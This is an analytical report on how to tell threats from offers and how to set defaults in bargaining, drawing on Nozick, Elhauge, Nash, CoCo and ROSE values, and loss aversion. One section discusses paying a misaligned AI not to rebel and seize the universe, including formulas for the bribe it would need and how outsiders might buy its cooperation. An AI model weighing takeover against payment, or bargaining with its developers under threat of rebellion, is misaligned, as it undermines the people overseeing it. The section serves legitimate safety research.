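An outsider who wants the storeroom robot to stop sorting parcels could threaten to smash 30 vases if it continues, or promise to donate 30 if it stops. Its designer would probably want it to resist the threat but consider the promise. To do that, the robot must be able to tell the two apart, which it can't do by comparing payoffs alone.

### The same payoffs with a different default

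Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. The example comes from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where Tobias Baumann points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both, a deal leaves each side better off than the worst case.

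A trade can produce the same figures. Suppose Alice has $9,500 and a pump, and Bob's only asset is $10,000 worth of stock that a flood is about to ruin. She offers to pump out his warehouse in exchange for a tenth of the stock. That tenth is worth $1,000 to Bob and, after the cost of pumping, $1,500 to Alice. A deal again leaves them with $11,000 and $9,000, and no deal leaves them with $9,500 and nothing. But if Alice had never approached him, Bob would have kept his $10,000 in the button case and lost everything in the flood.

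Stuart Armstrong draws the situation as a game tree. One player either leaves things at the default or makes a threat. The other then gives in or resists, and if they resist, the first player decides whether to carry out the threat. Giving in must be the best outcome for the threatener and worse than the default for the target, and carrying out the threat must cost the threatener something. Armstrong adds that, for extortion, carrying out the threat must also leave the target below the default. This excludes the common negotiating threat to walk away, which would only return the other side to the default.

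Extortion in this sense is not always unfair, since people can use it to get fair treatment. On some views of what counts as the default, many boycotts during the American civil rights movement did this.

The game tree doesn't specify the default, and the players often disagree about it. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default. For the Soviet Union, the default was that countries could station missiles with their allies, as the United States was doing in Turkey. When a company wants to cut pay, the union can point to a long-standing policy of decent pay, and management can reply that the default is to stay profitable in a declining industry.

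A photographer who photographs an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures looks like a blackmailer. If the couple happened to be in the background, the photographer seems to be charging for a favour. It is harder to say which the photographer is doing if only photographers who work near popular meeting places can make a living.

Both sides therefore have a reason to argue about what happens by default as well as the terms of a deal. A negotiator who warns that the army may get out of hand, or that the president is crazy, presents the threatened harm as something that will happen anyway, so that preventing it looks like a favour.

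### What normally happens and what ought to happen

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested two candidates for the default, which Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes as the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. They usually coincide. For example, people normally don't shoot strangers for refusing to hand over money, and doing so would be wrong.

Nozick gives an example in which the two baselines conflict. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Nozick's rule is to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Critics have objected both to his account of the two baselines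 and to choosing between them by the recipient's preference.

Suppose a child is drowning and the parent can't swim. A passer-by could easily save the child but demands $10,000. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university handout, applies three tests from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer to a similar case. The first compares the proposal with what would happen without the passer-by. The child would drown, so the proposal is an offer. The second compares it with what morality requires, so it is a threat if the passer-by has a duty to help. The third is based on how the proposal feels to the person who receives it.

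Even the first test can give two answers. According to *Coercion* (2026), a companion handout on Nozick, the demand is a threat if people are routinely rescued and an offer if they are routinely left to drown. The moral test depends on whether people have a duty to rescue strangers, which is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that if nobody has this duty, a passer-by could charge an exorbitant price for an easy rescue without threatening anyone.

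Wertheimer accepts several baselines and chooses between them according to the purpose of the question. This may suit philosophers, who can ask separately whether a contract is binding and whether somebody is to blame, but an agent that has to pay or refuse needs a single answer.

Threats and offers both change the advantages and disadvantages of an action, so theories that start from those changes need a baseline to tell the two apart. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) suggests asking instead whether one party has used a large difference in power, typically the ability to use force, to limit what the other can do. This explains what gunmen and police officers have in common, but gives less guidance about a passer-by who uses no force.

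### What the other party would have done

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a purely factual test for legal disputes. A threat is *contrived* if the threatener would not have taken the threatened action had they been unable to communicate a threat. If they would have taken it anyway, the threat is an *uncontrived warning*.

The argument compares three outcomes: the original contract C, the changed contract M that the threatener wants, and the threatened action T. The recipient prefers C to M and M to T. The threatener likes M best, so the test depends on how they rank the other two:

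M > C > T: contrived threat

M > T > C: uncontrived warning

If courts refuse to enforce deals that result from contrived threats, the threatener has nothing to gain from making one and keeps to the original contract. If courts also refuse to enforce deals that follow uncontrived warnings, the party who gave the warning goes ahead with T, which both parties like less than M.

With the button, Alice gets $11,000 from M, $10,000 from C and $9,500 from T, so her threat is contrived. Suppose instead that Bob is a competitor and destroying his money would earn her $500. She would then press the button even if she couldn't bargain with him, and he should be glad of the chance to pay her $1,000 not to.

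Elhauge argues that banning contrived threats does not prevent worthwhile deals. If a change benefits the threatener more than it harms the recipient, the threatener can pay the recipient to agree and still gain.

A contrived threat can be credible. Alice might press the button to save face, or to frighten her next victim, even though she would never have pressed it if she hadn't made the threat. She might also sign a contract beforehand that fines her for backing down. Her threat would still be contrived, because she would have had no reason to sign the contract if she couldn't make threats. For the same reason, an agent's threats are still contrived if it makes itself more vindictive so that they look like warnings.

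The test can give a different result from Nozick's. If the slave owner really would have continued the beatings, his proposal is an uncontrived warning, however wrong the beatings are. Elhauge objects that a moral baseline can make things worse in such cases, because blocking the deal ensures that the immoral act happens.

It also helps with two of Armstrong's disputed cases. A photographer who would otherwise have sold the pictures to a newspaper is giving a warning. One who would have deleted them is making a threat, and so is one who took them only in the hope of selling them to the couple. (The law may still forbid the first deal, because it hides information from other people.)

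In the pay dispute, the question is whether management would cut pay if it had no chance to bargain. The size of the demand matters too. In one of Elhauge's examples, a supplier has agreed to sell metal castings for 50 cents. Metal prices then rise, and rivals now charge 55 cents. If the supplier refuses to deliver for less than 55 cents, that could be a warning, but refusing to deliver for less than 75 is contrived.

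In the drowning child case, the passer-by is making a threat if they would have jumped in anyway, and an offer if they would have walked on. Elhauge discusses a similar case from 1849, in which three whaling ships found a fourth stranded in the Arctic and bought its oil very cheaply. The US Supreme Court held that the sale was unenforceable. The three ships could have made a good profit at the standard salvage rate, so they would have taken the oil even if they couldn't threaten to leave it.

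A ship that searches for wrecks as a business is different. If the standard rate doesn't cover the cost of searching, a demand for a higher rate is an uncontrived warning, because the ship wouldn't have been there without it.

The test is hard to apply mainly because nobody observes what would have happened without the threat. People can fake anger, or work themselves into it, to make a harmful act look inevitable. Courts in contract cases therefore look for an objective reason for the threatened action, and an agent could do the same. The test also fails when two parties are splitting a surplus that they can only create together. Each would accept a worse price if it couldn't hold out for a better one, so both are making contrived threats. Bargaining theory has other ways to choose a default for such cases.

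### Whether it helps to be known to refuse

Another approach is to call a proposal a threat if the target would gain from being known to refuse such proposals, and an offer otherwise. If Alice knows that Bob never gives in to threats, she has no reason to mention the button, and he keeps his $10,000. But if she knows that he never pays for help, she leaves the pump at home, and he loses everything.

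Whether a reputation for refusing protects a target from extortion can depend on who else is watching. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter can carry out the threat to frighten the other nineteen, so a reputation for refusing may not protect that target. With one target and many possible extorters, the target has the advantage. It has a strong reason to refuse, because giving in would invite more threats, and no extorter has other targets to impress. This may be why governments do fairly well by refusing to negotiate with terrorists. When there are many extorters and many targets, several stable patterns are possible.

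Somebody who threatens to wreck a mutually beneficial deal is in a weaker position than an extorter. Other potential partners can avoid a person with that reputation, whereas an extorter's targets can't simply leave. Armstrong concludes that threats to wreck a deal are easier to resist than extortion.

The ability to predict each other well doesn't determine whether the threatener or the target wins. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's source code. The target could commit to refusing so that the threatener gives up, but the threatener could equally commit to carrying out the threat so that the target gives in.

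The table applies these approaches to three possible rescuers of the drowning child.

| Default or test | Passer-by who would have helped anyway | Passer-by who would have walked on | Swimmer who patrols the beach for fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What normally happens | Threat if strangers usually help | Threat if strangers usually help | Offer if fees are customary |
| What ought to happen | Threat if there is a duty to help | Threat if there is a duty to help | Threat if there is a duty to help for free |
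| What the rescuer would have done | Threat | Offer | Offer up to the fee that keeps the patrol going, threat above it |
| Whether being known to refuse helps | Threat, unless the passer-by wants to impress others | Offer | Offer, since nobody would patrol for parents who never pay |

The last two tests mostly agree, and they are the most useful for an agent that wants to avoid exploitation, because they predict what will happen if it refuses. Neither determines whether a threat is legitimate. For example, some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. Baumann notes that such a law technically extorts an egoist who would by default do nothing, although the average person benefits from it. An agent that refused every threat would ignore the law.

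### What it takes to move the agent

Once the default is fixed, we can calculate how large a threat or bribe must be to work. The calculations below are original to this report and use the absolute and status-quo versions of the 1,000-unit agent, with current holdings as both the default and the reference point. They assume that the agent believes what it hears and considers one proposal at a time. They subtract effort at face value rather than treating it as a loss.

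| Price | Absolute version | Status-quo version (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bribe for a task that costs 50 in effort | 50 | 50 |
| Smallest threatened loss for the same task | 50 | 25 |
| Smallest bribe for handing over 50 units | 50 | 100 |
| Most it will hand over to avoid losing 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Most future gain it will give up to avoid losing 100 | 100 | 200 |

The status-quo version scores a loss of 25 at −50, so it will do 50 units' worth of work to prevent it. Refusing and letting the threatener carry out the threat would have left it 25 better off. If effort also counts as a loss, getting the same work takes a bribe of 100 or a threatened loss of 50, so the bribe must still be twice as large as the threatened loss.

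Counting losses double doesn't change how much the agent will hand over when the demand is also a loss. Handing over d units scores −2d and losing 100 scores −200, so the agent hands over at most 100, as the absolute version would. A threatener can get more by asking for something the agent doesn't yet count as its own. The agent would give up as many as 200 units of future earnings, because this lowers its score by 200 points, the same as losing 100 units it already has. An agent whose reference point already included those earnings would count giving them up as a loss, and would again stop at 100.

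A threatener can extract more from a loss-averse agent if the agent counts the threatened harm as a loss. But if the agent refuses all threats, the threatener has to present the harm as the default, so that the proposal looks like an offer. The agent then counts the rescue as a gain, and will do only 25 units' worth of work to save 25 units.

Diminishing sensitivity makes uncertain threats less effective. With an exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, an agent will pay d to remove a 50% chance of losing 100 as long as

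λd^0.88 ≤ 0.5 × λ × 100^0.88.

The two λs cancel, and d comes to about 45, compared with 50 for the absolute version. The agent would pay about 0.53 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 1. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve for losses raises this payment to about 2.55, so the agent can end up paying more than twice the expected loss to avoid a threat that will almost certainly not be carried out.

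### Pay that workers can lose

A payer can turn a bribe into a threat by paying first. If an employer promises 25 for a task that takes 50 worth of effort, the status-quo version of the agent refuses. The employer could instead hand over the 25, wait until the agent's reference point includes it, and then threaten to take it back. The agent would do the work and end up 25 worse off than if it had never met the employer.

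Tanjim Hossain and John List tested a version of this at a Chinese high-tech factory in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2012). Some workers could earn a bonus by meeting production targets. Others heard that they had provisionally received the bonus and would lose money from it if they missed the targets. Both schemes raised productivity, but for teams the second raised it by about 1% more than the first.

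Paul Ferraro and Dustin Tracy later combined the results of many such experiments in *A Reassessment of the Potential for Loss-Framed Incentive Contracts to Increase Productivity* (2022). On average, presenting pay as a possible loss raised productivity by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was 0.33 in laboratory experiments but only 0.02 in field experiments. They found signs that laboratory studies with weak results had gone unpublished. In their own experiment the effect was 0.12, and they could detect it only among the roughly 20% of workers who preferred the loss contract.

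These studies compare output under bonuses of equal size, so they don't measure λ directly. Workers may not have thought of the provisional bonus as theirs, or may have had little room to work harder. Still, the field results give little reason to expect a threat to move people as much as a bribe twice its size. That calculation is more reliable for an agent designed with λ = 2.

### When a threat is worth making

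Whether a threat is worth making also depends on what it costs the threatener. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, also by Baumann, describes this with three ratios. For Alice's button they are:

- r₁, the threatener's possible gain divided by the cost of carrying out the threat: 1,000/500 = 2.
- r₂, the target's cost of giving in divided by the further harm if the threatener carries out the threat: 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
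- t, the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener: 10,000/500 = 20.

As a rule of thumb, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1. If the button cost Alice $5,000, r₁ would be only 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, r₂ would be 9, and Bob would gain little by paying.

The first two ratios also give break-even probabilities. If Alice always carries out her threat when Bob refuses, she breaks even if he gives in with probability 1/(1 + r₁), or one in three. Bob should pay if he thinks the probability that she will press the button is above r₂/(1 + r₂), or 10%.

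Loss aversion makes an agent more reluctant to threaten others, but can make it an easier target. If Alice had λ = 2, the $500 cost would count as $1,000, and she would need at least an even chance of success. If Bob had λ = 2 and paid from his savings, his threshold would still be 10%. If Alice asked for $1,000 of his future earnings instead, his threshold would fall to 5%.

The third ratio is harder to interpret because multiplying Bob's utility by ten would multiply t by ten without changing anything he does. The ratio makes sense here because both utilities are in dollars.

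Targets can try to change the ratios. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Pressing her button would then effectively cost her $2,500 and him $11,000, which lowers r₁ to 0.4 and t to 4.4. Bob could also keep his wealth in a form that Alice can't use. If he had a doctorate instead of money, she could threaten to annul it, but he would have nothing to give her. He could also change his own utility by adding a floor or a surrogate goal.

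### Paying an agent not to seize everything

Bribes can be extremely expensive if the agent has a better alternative to cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a future AI with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. The AI could rebel and try to take over the universe, but the developers want to pay it to cooperate.

Suppose its utility is linear in resources, W is everything there is to seize, and rebellion succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. If it expects to receive a promised payment x with probability q, it cooperates when

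qx > pW.

If p = 0.5 and the AI fully trusts the payment, x must be more than half the universe. If the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developers will pay, they must offer about 98% of it. The AI might reasonably doubt such a promise, and if the developers kept it, the AI might be able to seize the rest.

Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, with a utility of

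u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets the strength of the risk aversion. This is an absolute utility, and it can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more than a modest sum. The AI cooperates when

q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p, or x > (1/α) ln(q/(q − p)).

With α = 0.01, p = 0.5 and q = 0.51, the payment must be about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. If α is ten thousand times smaller, the payment rises to about $3.94 million, which a very capable AI could still afford.

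Loss aversion would not have the same effect. Suppose the status-quo version weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. It holds 1,000 units and has an even chance of gaining W, but loses everything if it fails. It cooperates for any payment above 0.5W − 1,000, while the absolute version requires more than 0.5W − 500, so loss aversion saves the payer only 500 units. Diminishing sensitivity with an exponent of 0.88 lowers the price to about 45% of W when the AI starts with nothing. The price becomes small only if utility levels off as wealth grows.

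Paying an AI not to rebel resembles paying a ransom. By Elhauge's test, the payment is a trade if the AI would have rebelled without it, and a response to a contrived threat if the AI was only pretending. Forethought's scheme gives the AI less reason to pretend, because it pays the AI for doing its work. Forethought also points out that an AI with good goals would probably spend the money on things its developers value, so the developers would get most of the benefit back.

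No payment is large enough if the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier AIs that are less sure of success and could help make later ones safe. Too much risk aversion is also a problem. The AI with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10, but a sufficiently risk-averse AI would steal the $10.

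Training may not produce the intended preference either. Developers can offer an AI small gambles, but can't safely give it a real opportunity to take over the world. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models trained on low stakes remained substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse at astronomically high ones. This is encouraging, but the high-stakes questions were hypothetical, and a model might behave differently given a real opportunity. A capable AI might also reason its way out of such odd preferences.

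Outsiders could also try to buy the AI's cooperation. Forethought replies that the AI would probably trust its developers more, and that a bigger offer can't make up for lower trust. If the AI gives the developers a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider at most a 50% chance of paying anything, even an offer of the whole universe fails. But by the same argument, if the AI gave the outsider a 60% chance of paying, an offer of about $180 would be enough.

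A risk-averse AI is also vulnerable to threats. With α = 0.01 and savings of $394, it would pay up to about $41 to remove a 1% chance of losing them, although the average loss is only $3.94. Forethought recommends paying the AI well above the minimum, in case developers have misjudged its risk aversion or its trust in them. But larger savings increase the amount a threatener could extract. With savings of $39,400, the same AI would pay about $38,900 to remove a 1% chance of losing everything. The developers could reduce this danger by promising to replace whatever a threatener destroys, provided that the AI believes them.

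## Setting the disagreement point in bargaining

Elhauge's test doesn't help when two parties are splitting a surplus that they can only create together. In bargaining theory, the parties divide whatever they can gain beyond the *disagreement point*, the outcome they get if talks fail, so there is no need to decide who is threatening whom. The drawback is that anyone who can make failure worse for the other side can claim a larger share.

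### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can benefit from working together in more than one way. Let d₁ and d₂ be the utilities they get without a deal, and u₁ and u₂ the utilities they get from some deal. Out of all the deals available, including lotteries between deals, Nash's solution is the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Nash derived this formula from three conditions: no other deal is better for both people, both gain equally if the situation looks the same from both sides, and ruling out deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice. Since utilities have no natural zero or unit, only this formula meets all three.

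In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, together worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. In return he gets a pen, a toy and a knife, together worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Jack kept the toy, they would gain 8 and 6, and the product would be 48.

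Adding 1,000 to all of Bill's utilities raises u₁ and d₁ equally, so his gain from every deal stays the same. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same deal still has the largest product. An agent therefore can't get better terms by having larger numbers in its utility function, and subtracting a fixed baseline from its utility doesn't change the deal it gets.

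Changing the curvature of a party's utility function changes the deal. Suppose two parties split 100, and one values money linearly while the other has diminishing sensitivity with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88. The first gets about 53 and the second about 47.

If both value money linearly, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. When they split 100, the first party's share is

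50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

A party with an outside offer of 20 therefore gets 60. It would also get 60 if it had no outside offer but could make the other side 20 worse off at no cost to itself. Nash's 1950 paper rules out the second case by assuming that neither person can affect the other without the other's consent.

### Alternatives, limits and targets

In negotiation textbooks, a party's *best alternative to a negotiated agreement* is what it will do if talks fail. Its *reservation value* is the worst deal it would accept, which should be worth the same to it as that alternative. Its *aspiration* is the deal it hopes for. The first two determine the disagreement point, while Nash's formula doesn't use the aspiration.

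Software negotiators may use all three. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which programs haggled over freight prices. A carrier on a route with a going rate of $2,000 accepts nothing below $1,850 and aims for $2,150. Most of the programs score a price by its position between the minimum and the target, so $2,000 scores 0.5. Both points stay fixed during a negotiation, so the other side can't move them.

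The other side's alternatives still matter. One program had trained only on isolated negotiations, so it had learned to bargain with counterparts that had no one else to deal with. When shippers became scarce and could choose between competing carriers, the share of its negotiations that ended in a match fell from 62% to 16%.

The tournament did not test how the framing of an offer affects a negotiator, but experiments on people have. *Loss Aversion and Bargaining* (Shalev, 1997) describes a 1985 study by Max Bazerman, Thomas Magliozzi and Margaret Neale. Subjects were more likely to reach agreement when the outcomes were presented as gains than as losses. The researchers attributed this to people giving up part of a prospective gain more readily than something they already have.

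Diminishing sensitivity could produce the same result, as it did in Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems. A seller who can settle for 80 or hold out for an even chance of 60 or 100 will settle if the reference point is 60, but hold out if it is 100.

### Bargaining under threat

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's bargaining theory to situations where the parties can harm each other. Each party first declares what it will do if talks fail, and is bound by that declaration. Together the declarations fix the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from that point as in the original theory. Each party therefore chooses its declaration for its effect on the final deal.

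Suppose two parties are splitting 100 units of utility equally when one of them gains the power to destroy 40 of the other's utility by giving up 10 of its own. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −40). A deal is now better than no deal by 150 in total, and each party gets half of that gain. The threatener therefore ends up with 65 and the other party with 35, so the threatener gains 15 without ever carrying out the threat.

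When the parties can pay each other, there is a short formula for the result, which Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit to the economist Lloyd Shapley. Let s be the largest total the parties can reach. Let d be the lead in payoff that the first party can secure if it tries to get as far ahead as possible and the second tries to stop it. The parties then get

s/2 + d/2 and s/2 − d/2.

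In the example, s is 100 and d is 30. A threat that does harm h at cost c gains the threatener (h − c)/2, so the threatener benefits whenever the harm exceeds the cost. Alice's button costs her $500 and would destroy Bob's $10,000, so under this formula Bob pays her $4,750, nearly five times the $1,000 she demanded.

The power to threaten isn't always obvious. Kohlberg and Neyman give a game in which each player has two moves:

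| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes up | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Player 1 goes down | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The players have the same range of possible payoffs, and each can guarantee itself 0. But by going up, player 1 gets one unit more than player 2, whatever player 2 does. The formula therefore splits the total of 3 into 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

They extend the method to larger groups to estimate how much officials could gain from the power to withhold approval. If the output of a large number of people depends on one official's approval, that official's position is worth 25% of the output. If two officials must both approve, their positions are worth 42% in total, but if either can approve alone, the total is only 8.5%. Penalties also reduce what officials can gain. If refusing without good reason carries an expected penalty equal to half of the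 lost output, the value of the single official's position falls from 25% to about 6%.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same division by splitting a game into two. If A and B are the two players' payoffs, then

(A, B) = ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2) + ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2).

The first part is purely competitive, since one player's gain is the other's loss, and the second is purely cooperative, since both players always get the same payoff. Each player's *CoCo value* (short for cooperative-competitive) is the payoff it gets from the first part when both play as well as they can, plus half of the highest total payoff in the second.

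In their example, two hot-dog sellers choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where the first makes $300 and the second $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. The cooperative part gives each seller half of this, $340, and the competitive part moves $100 from the second to the first to reflect the first's advantage. The first therefore gets $440 and the second $240, so the first pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

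This seems reasonable for hot-dog sellers, who would have gone to the beach anyway. It becomes a problem when people can invent new ways to hurt each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, an online post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, points out that anyone who acquires a weapon that others would pay $1,000 to avoid can collect $500 under this rule, even if they don't want to use the weapon. If the threatener in the 100-unit example could destroy 140 instead of 40, it would get 115 and the target would get −15, so the target would have been better off never meeting the threatener.

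Each extra unit of harm a party can threaten is worth half a unit to that party, so it would spend up to half a unit to gain the ability to threaten it. If both parties increase their threats equally, the split stays the same and both have wasted what they spent.

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions. Diffractor concludes that we should drop the condition that a player who gains an extra option must never end up with less. Kalai and Kalai defend this condition by arguing that an arbiter should reward people, or at least not punish them, for revealing what they could do. That makes sense for useful options, but some options can leave a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well because the other driver has to swerve. If the first driver's car had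 a steering wheel, the other could demand that the first driver sometimes swerve.

The condition also treats people who choose to do harm like people who can't avoid it. One might pay a neighbour a lot to prevent damage the neighbour couldn't otherwise help causing, but it doesn't follow that one should pay the same to a neighbour who could choose not to cause it.

### Fallbacks the parties would really choose

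Diffractor's first alternative requires the disagreement point to be an equilibrium, where each party's fallback is its best response to the other's. Losing 10 to destroy 40 fails this test, because the threatener would do better to leave the other party alone if talks failed. The disagreement point therefore returns to (0, 0) and the split to 50–50.

This rule is very sensitive to small changes in preferences. If the threatener lost 0.01 by destroying the 40, the split would be 50–50. If it gained 0.01, the fallback would be genuine and the split would be about 70–30. A commenter on the post warned that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. Here, an agent that learned to enjoy the other's loss very slightly would gain 20.

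There may also be several equilibria. In Kohlberg and Neyman's game, up-left and down-right are both equilibria, so the players could end up with 2 and 1 or with 1 and 2. Diffractor would let the parties coordinate their fallbacks with a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, which makes equilibria easier to compute but allows every division in between. With more than two parties, the rule must also specify whether those outside a coalition act together or separately.

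The commenter who warned about changed preferences also questioned whether a threat lacks credibility just because carrying it out would hurt the threatener. An agent that can choose its whole policy in advance may do best by committing to drive straight in Chicken, and its threat to do so is then credible. Another suggestion in the comments is to use whatever actually happens when talks fail as the disagreement point, although nobody observes this if the parties always agree.

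### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction). The simplest case is one in which Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob has three options:

| Option | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 30 | 50 |
| Z | 20 | −60 |

Y has the highest total, 80. Under the CoCo value, Bob threatens Z, which would leave him 80 ahead of Alice, so he gets all 80. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob 10, just enough to make Y as good for him as his favourite, X, and each ends up with 40. Z has no effect here because Bob would never choose it for its own sake.

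Diffractor proves that this is the only outcome in the simple case that meets five conditions:

- Each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.
- The players reach the highest available total.
- Adding an option equivalent to one that a player already has changes nothing.
- Bob never loses by gaining options.
- Giving a player a free way to destroy utility, usable alongside any other action, changes nothing.

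The proof starts with an easier game, in which Bob's only options are Y and a button that gives each player 40. Bob can guarantee himself 40, Alice can't get less than 40, and the highest total is 80, so each must get exactly 40. Next, the proof lets Bob destroy as much of either player's utility as he likes. By the last condition, this changes nothing. Adding X and Z also changes nothing, because Bob could already produce both by pressing the button and then destroying some utility. Finally, removing the button and the power to destroy utility leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than 40, but X still guarantees him 40. The total is still 80, so Alice gets the other 40.

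When both players can act, each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over two orders of play, one in which it moves first and one in which it moves second. The first player picks the action that gives it the most after paying the other just enough to cooperate, assuming the other would otherwise do whatever is best for itself. The second player gets the rest of the highest available total. Diffractor also proves uniqueness for this case, but considers some of the proof's conditions less natural.

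If two parties split 100, whoever moves first can claim all of it except what the other could get by refusing. The table compares the three rules.

| Situation of the first party | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can destroy 40 of the other's utility at a cost of 10 | 65–35 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Earns 5 by destroying 40 of the other's utility | 72.5–27.5 | 72.5–27.5 | 52.5–47.5 |
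| Has an outside offer of 20 | 60–40 | 60–40 | 60–40 |

All three rules reward a good outside offer. Only the ROSE value bases the reward for a harmful alternative on how much the threatener would gain from it, not on how much the other party would suffer.

The ROSE value excludes only some threats. Its fifth condition covers harm that a player can add to any outcome, but not harm that applies only to choices the threatener dislikes. Suppose Alice learns to sabotage X, making it worthless to Bob, without affecting Y. If she moves first, Bob's best response is now Y, which gives him 30 and her 50. If Bob moves first, she still gets 40. Her average rises from 40 to 45, and Bob's falls to 35. She therefore has a reason to develop this threat, but little reason to develop a crueller one, because making X even worse for Bob would gain her nothing more.

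Readers raised other objections. A baker who has already baked a loaf can only hand it over or throw it away, so under the ROSE value a customer pays almost nothing for it. The baker therefore has to agree on a price before buying the flour. Another reader doubted that an agent should resist every such threat. Defending gold makes stealing it less attractive, but a thief with a rule against giving in to threats would have to try to steal it anyway. If the parties can't pay each other, a game can also have several ROSE values. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which to use, with a better fallback in each round, but one stubborn player could still refuse in any round.

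### Refusing some of the time

An agent can use these rules to decide what to aim for, but the other side may use a different rule or demand more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed accepting an unfair demand only with a probability low enough to make the demand unprofitable. Suppose two parties are splitting 10 and the agent considers 5 each to be fair, but the other side claims 6. The agent accepts with a probability just below 5/6, so the claimant gets slightly less on average than the 5 it could have had by asking for a fair split. If the claim is 9, the probability is just below 5/9.

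Always refusing unfair claims would deter them equally well, but the agent would get nothing whenever somebody made one. If it instead accepts a claim of 6 about five times in six, it gets about 3.3 on average. The two parties also usually reach a deal even when one sincerely believes that it deserves 6.

More generally, if the fair share is F, the other side demands D, and it would get R if the agent refused, the agent accepts with a probability just below

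(F − R)/(D − R).

In the threat example, the threatener demands 65 when 50 is fair, and gets −10 if the agent refuses. The agent should accept with a probability just below 0.8, so that the threatener averages slightly less than 50 and has no reason to threaten. If it threatens anyway, the agent averages about 20, compared with 35 if it always gave in.

An agent must include any later offers in R. If it judges each offer separately, another side that opens by claiming 9 and falls back to 5 after a refusal will average about 7.2. If a fair deal is still available after a refusal, R equals F and the agent should never accept the unfair one. This rule is hard to apply in practice because the other side may have a good reason to improve its offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

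The policy also depends on the agent's idea of a fair share, which is itself a reference point. If the agent revises that idea whenever others reject its terms, they can teach it that a 6–4 split in their favor is fair, and it will then accept a claim of 6 every time.

A more basic objection is that a threatener can commit to ignoring the target's policy, just as a target can commit to refusing. Against a threatener that will make its demand regardless, the agent loses 15 on average by following the policy. The policy's defenders reply that such threateners exist only because somebody expects targets to give in. But the threatener can equally argue that targets that refuse exist only because somebody expects threateners to back down.

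Defenders also say that the agent should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, but not to avoid somebody who has made themselves behave like a boulder to get their way. To tell these cases apart, the agent again has to find out what the other party would have done without the threat. Other facts may favour one side, such as whether the targets of threats can organise. When two parties' commitments are incompatible, somebody carries out a threat, and safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the harm.

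### When the bargainer is loss-averse

Loss aversion has no effect on a bargain in which no possible outcome is a loss. If the status-quo version of the 1,000-unit agent (λ = 2) splits 100 with an absolute agent, and failure leaves them where they started, each gets 50.

Now suppose the absolute agent can destroy 40 of the status-quo agent's units by giving up 10 of its own. The status-quo agent scores that loss at −80. If the threatener's share is x, Nash's product becomes (x + 10)(180 − x), which is largest when x is 85. The loss-averse target therefore keeps 15, whereas an absolute target would have kept 35.

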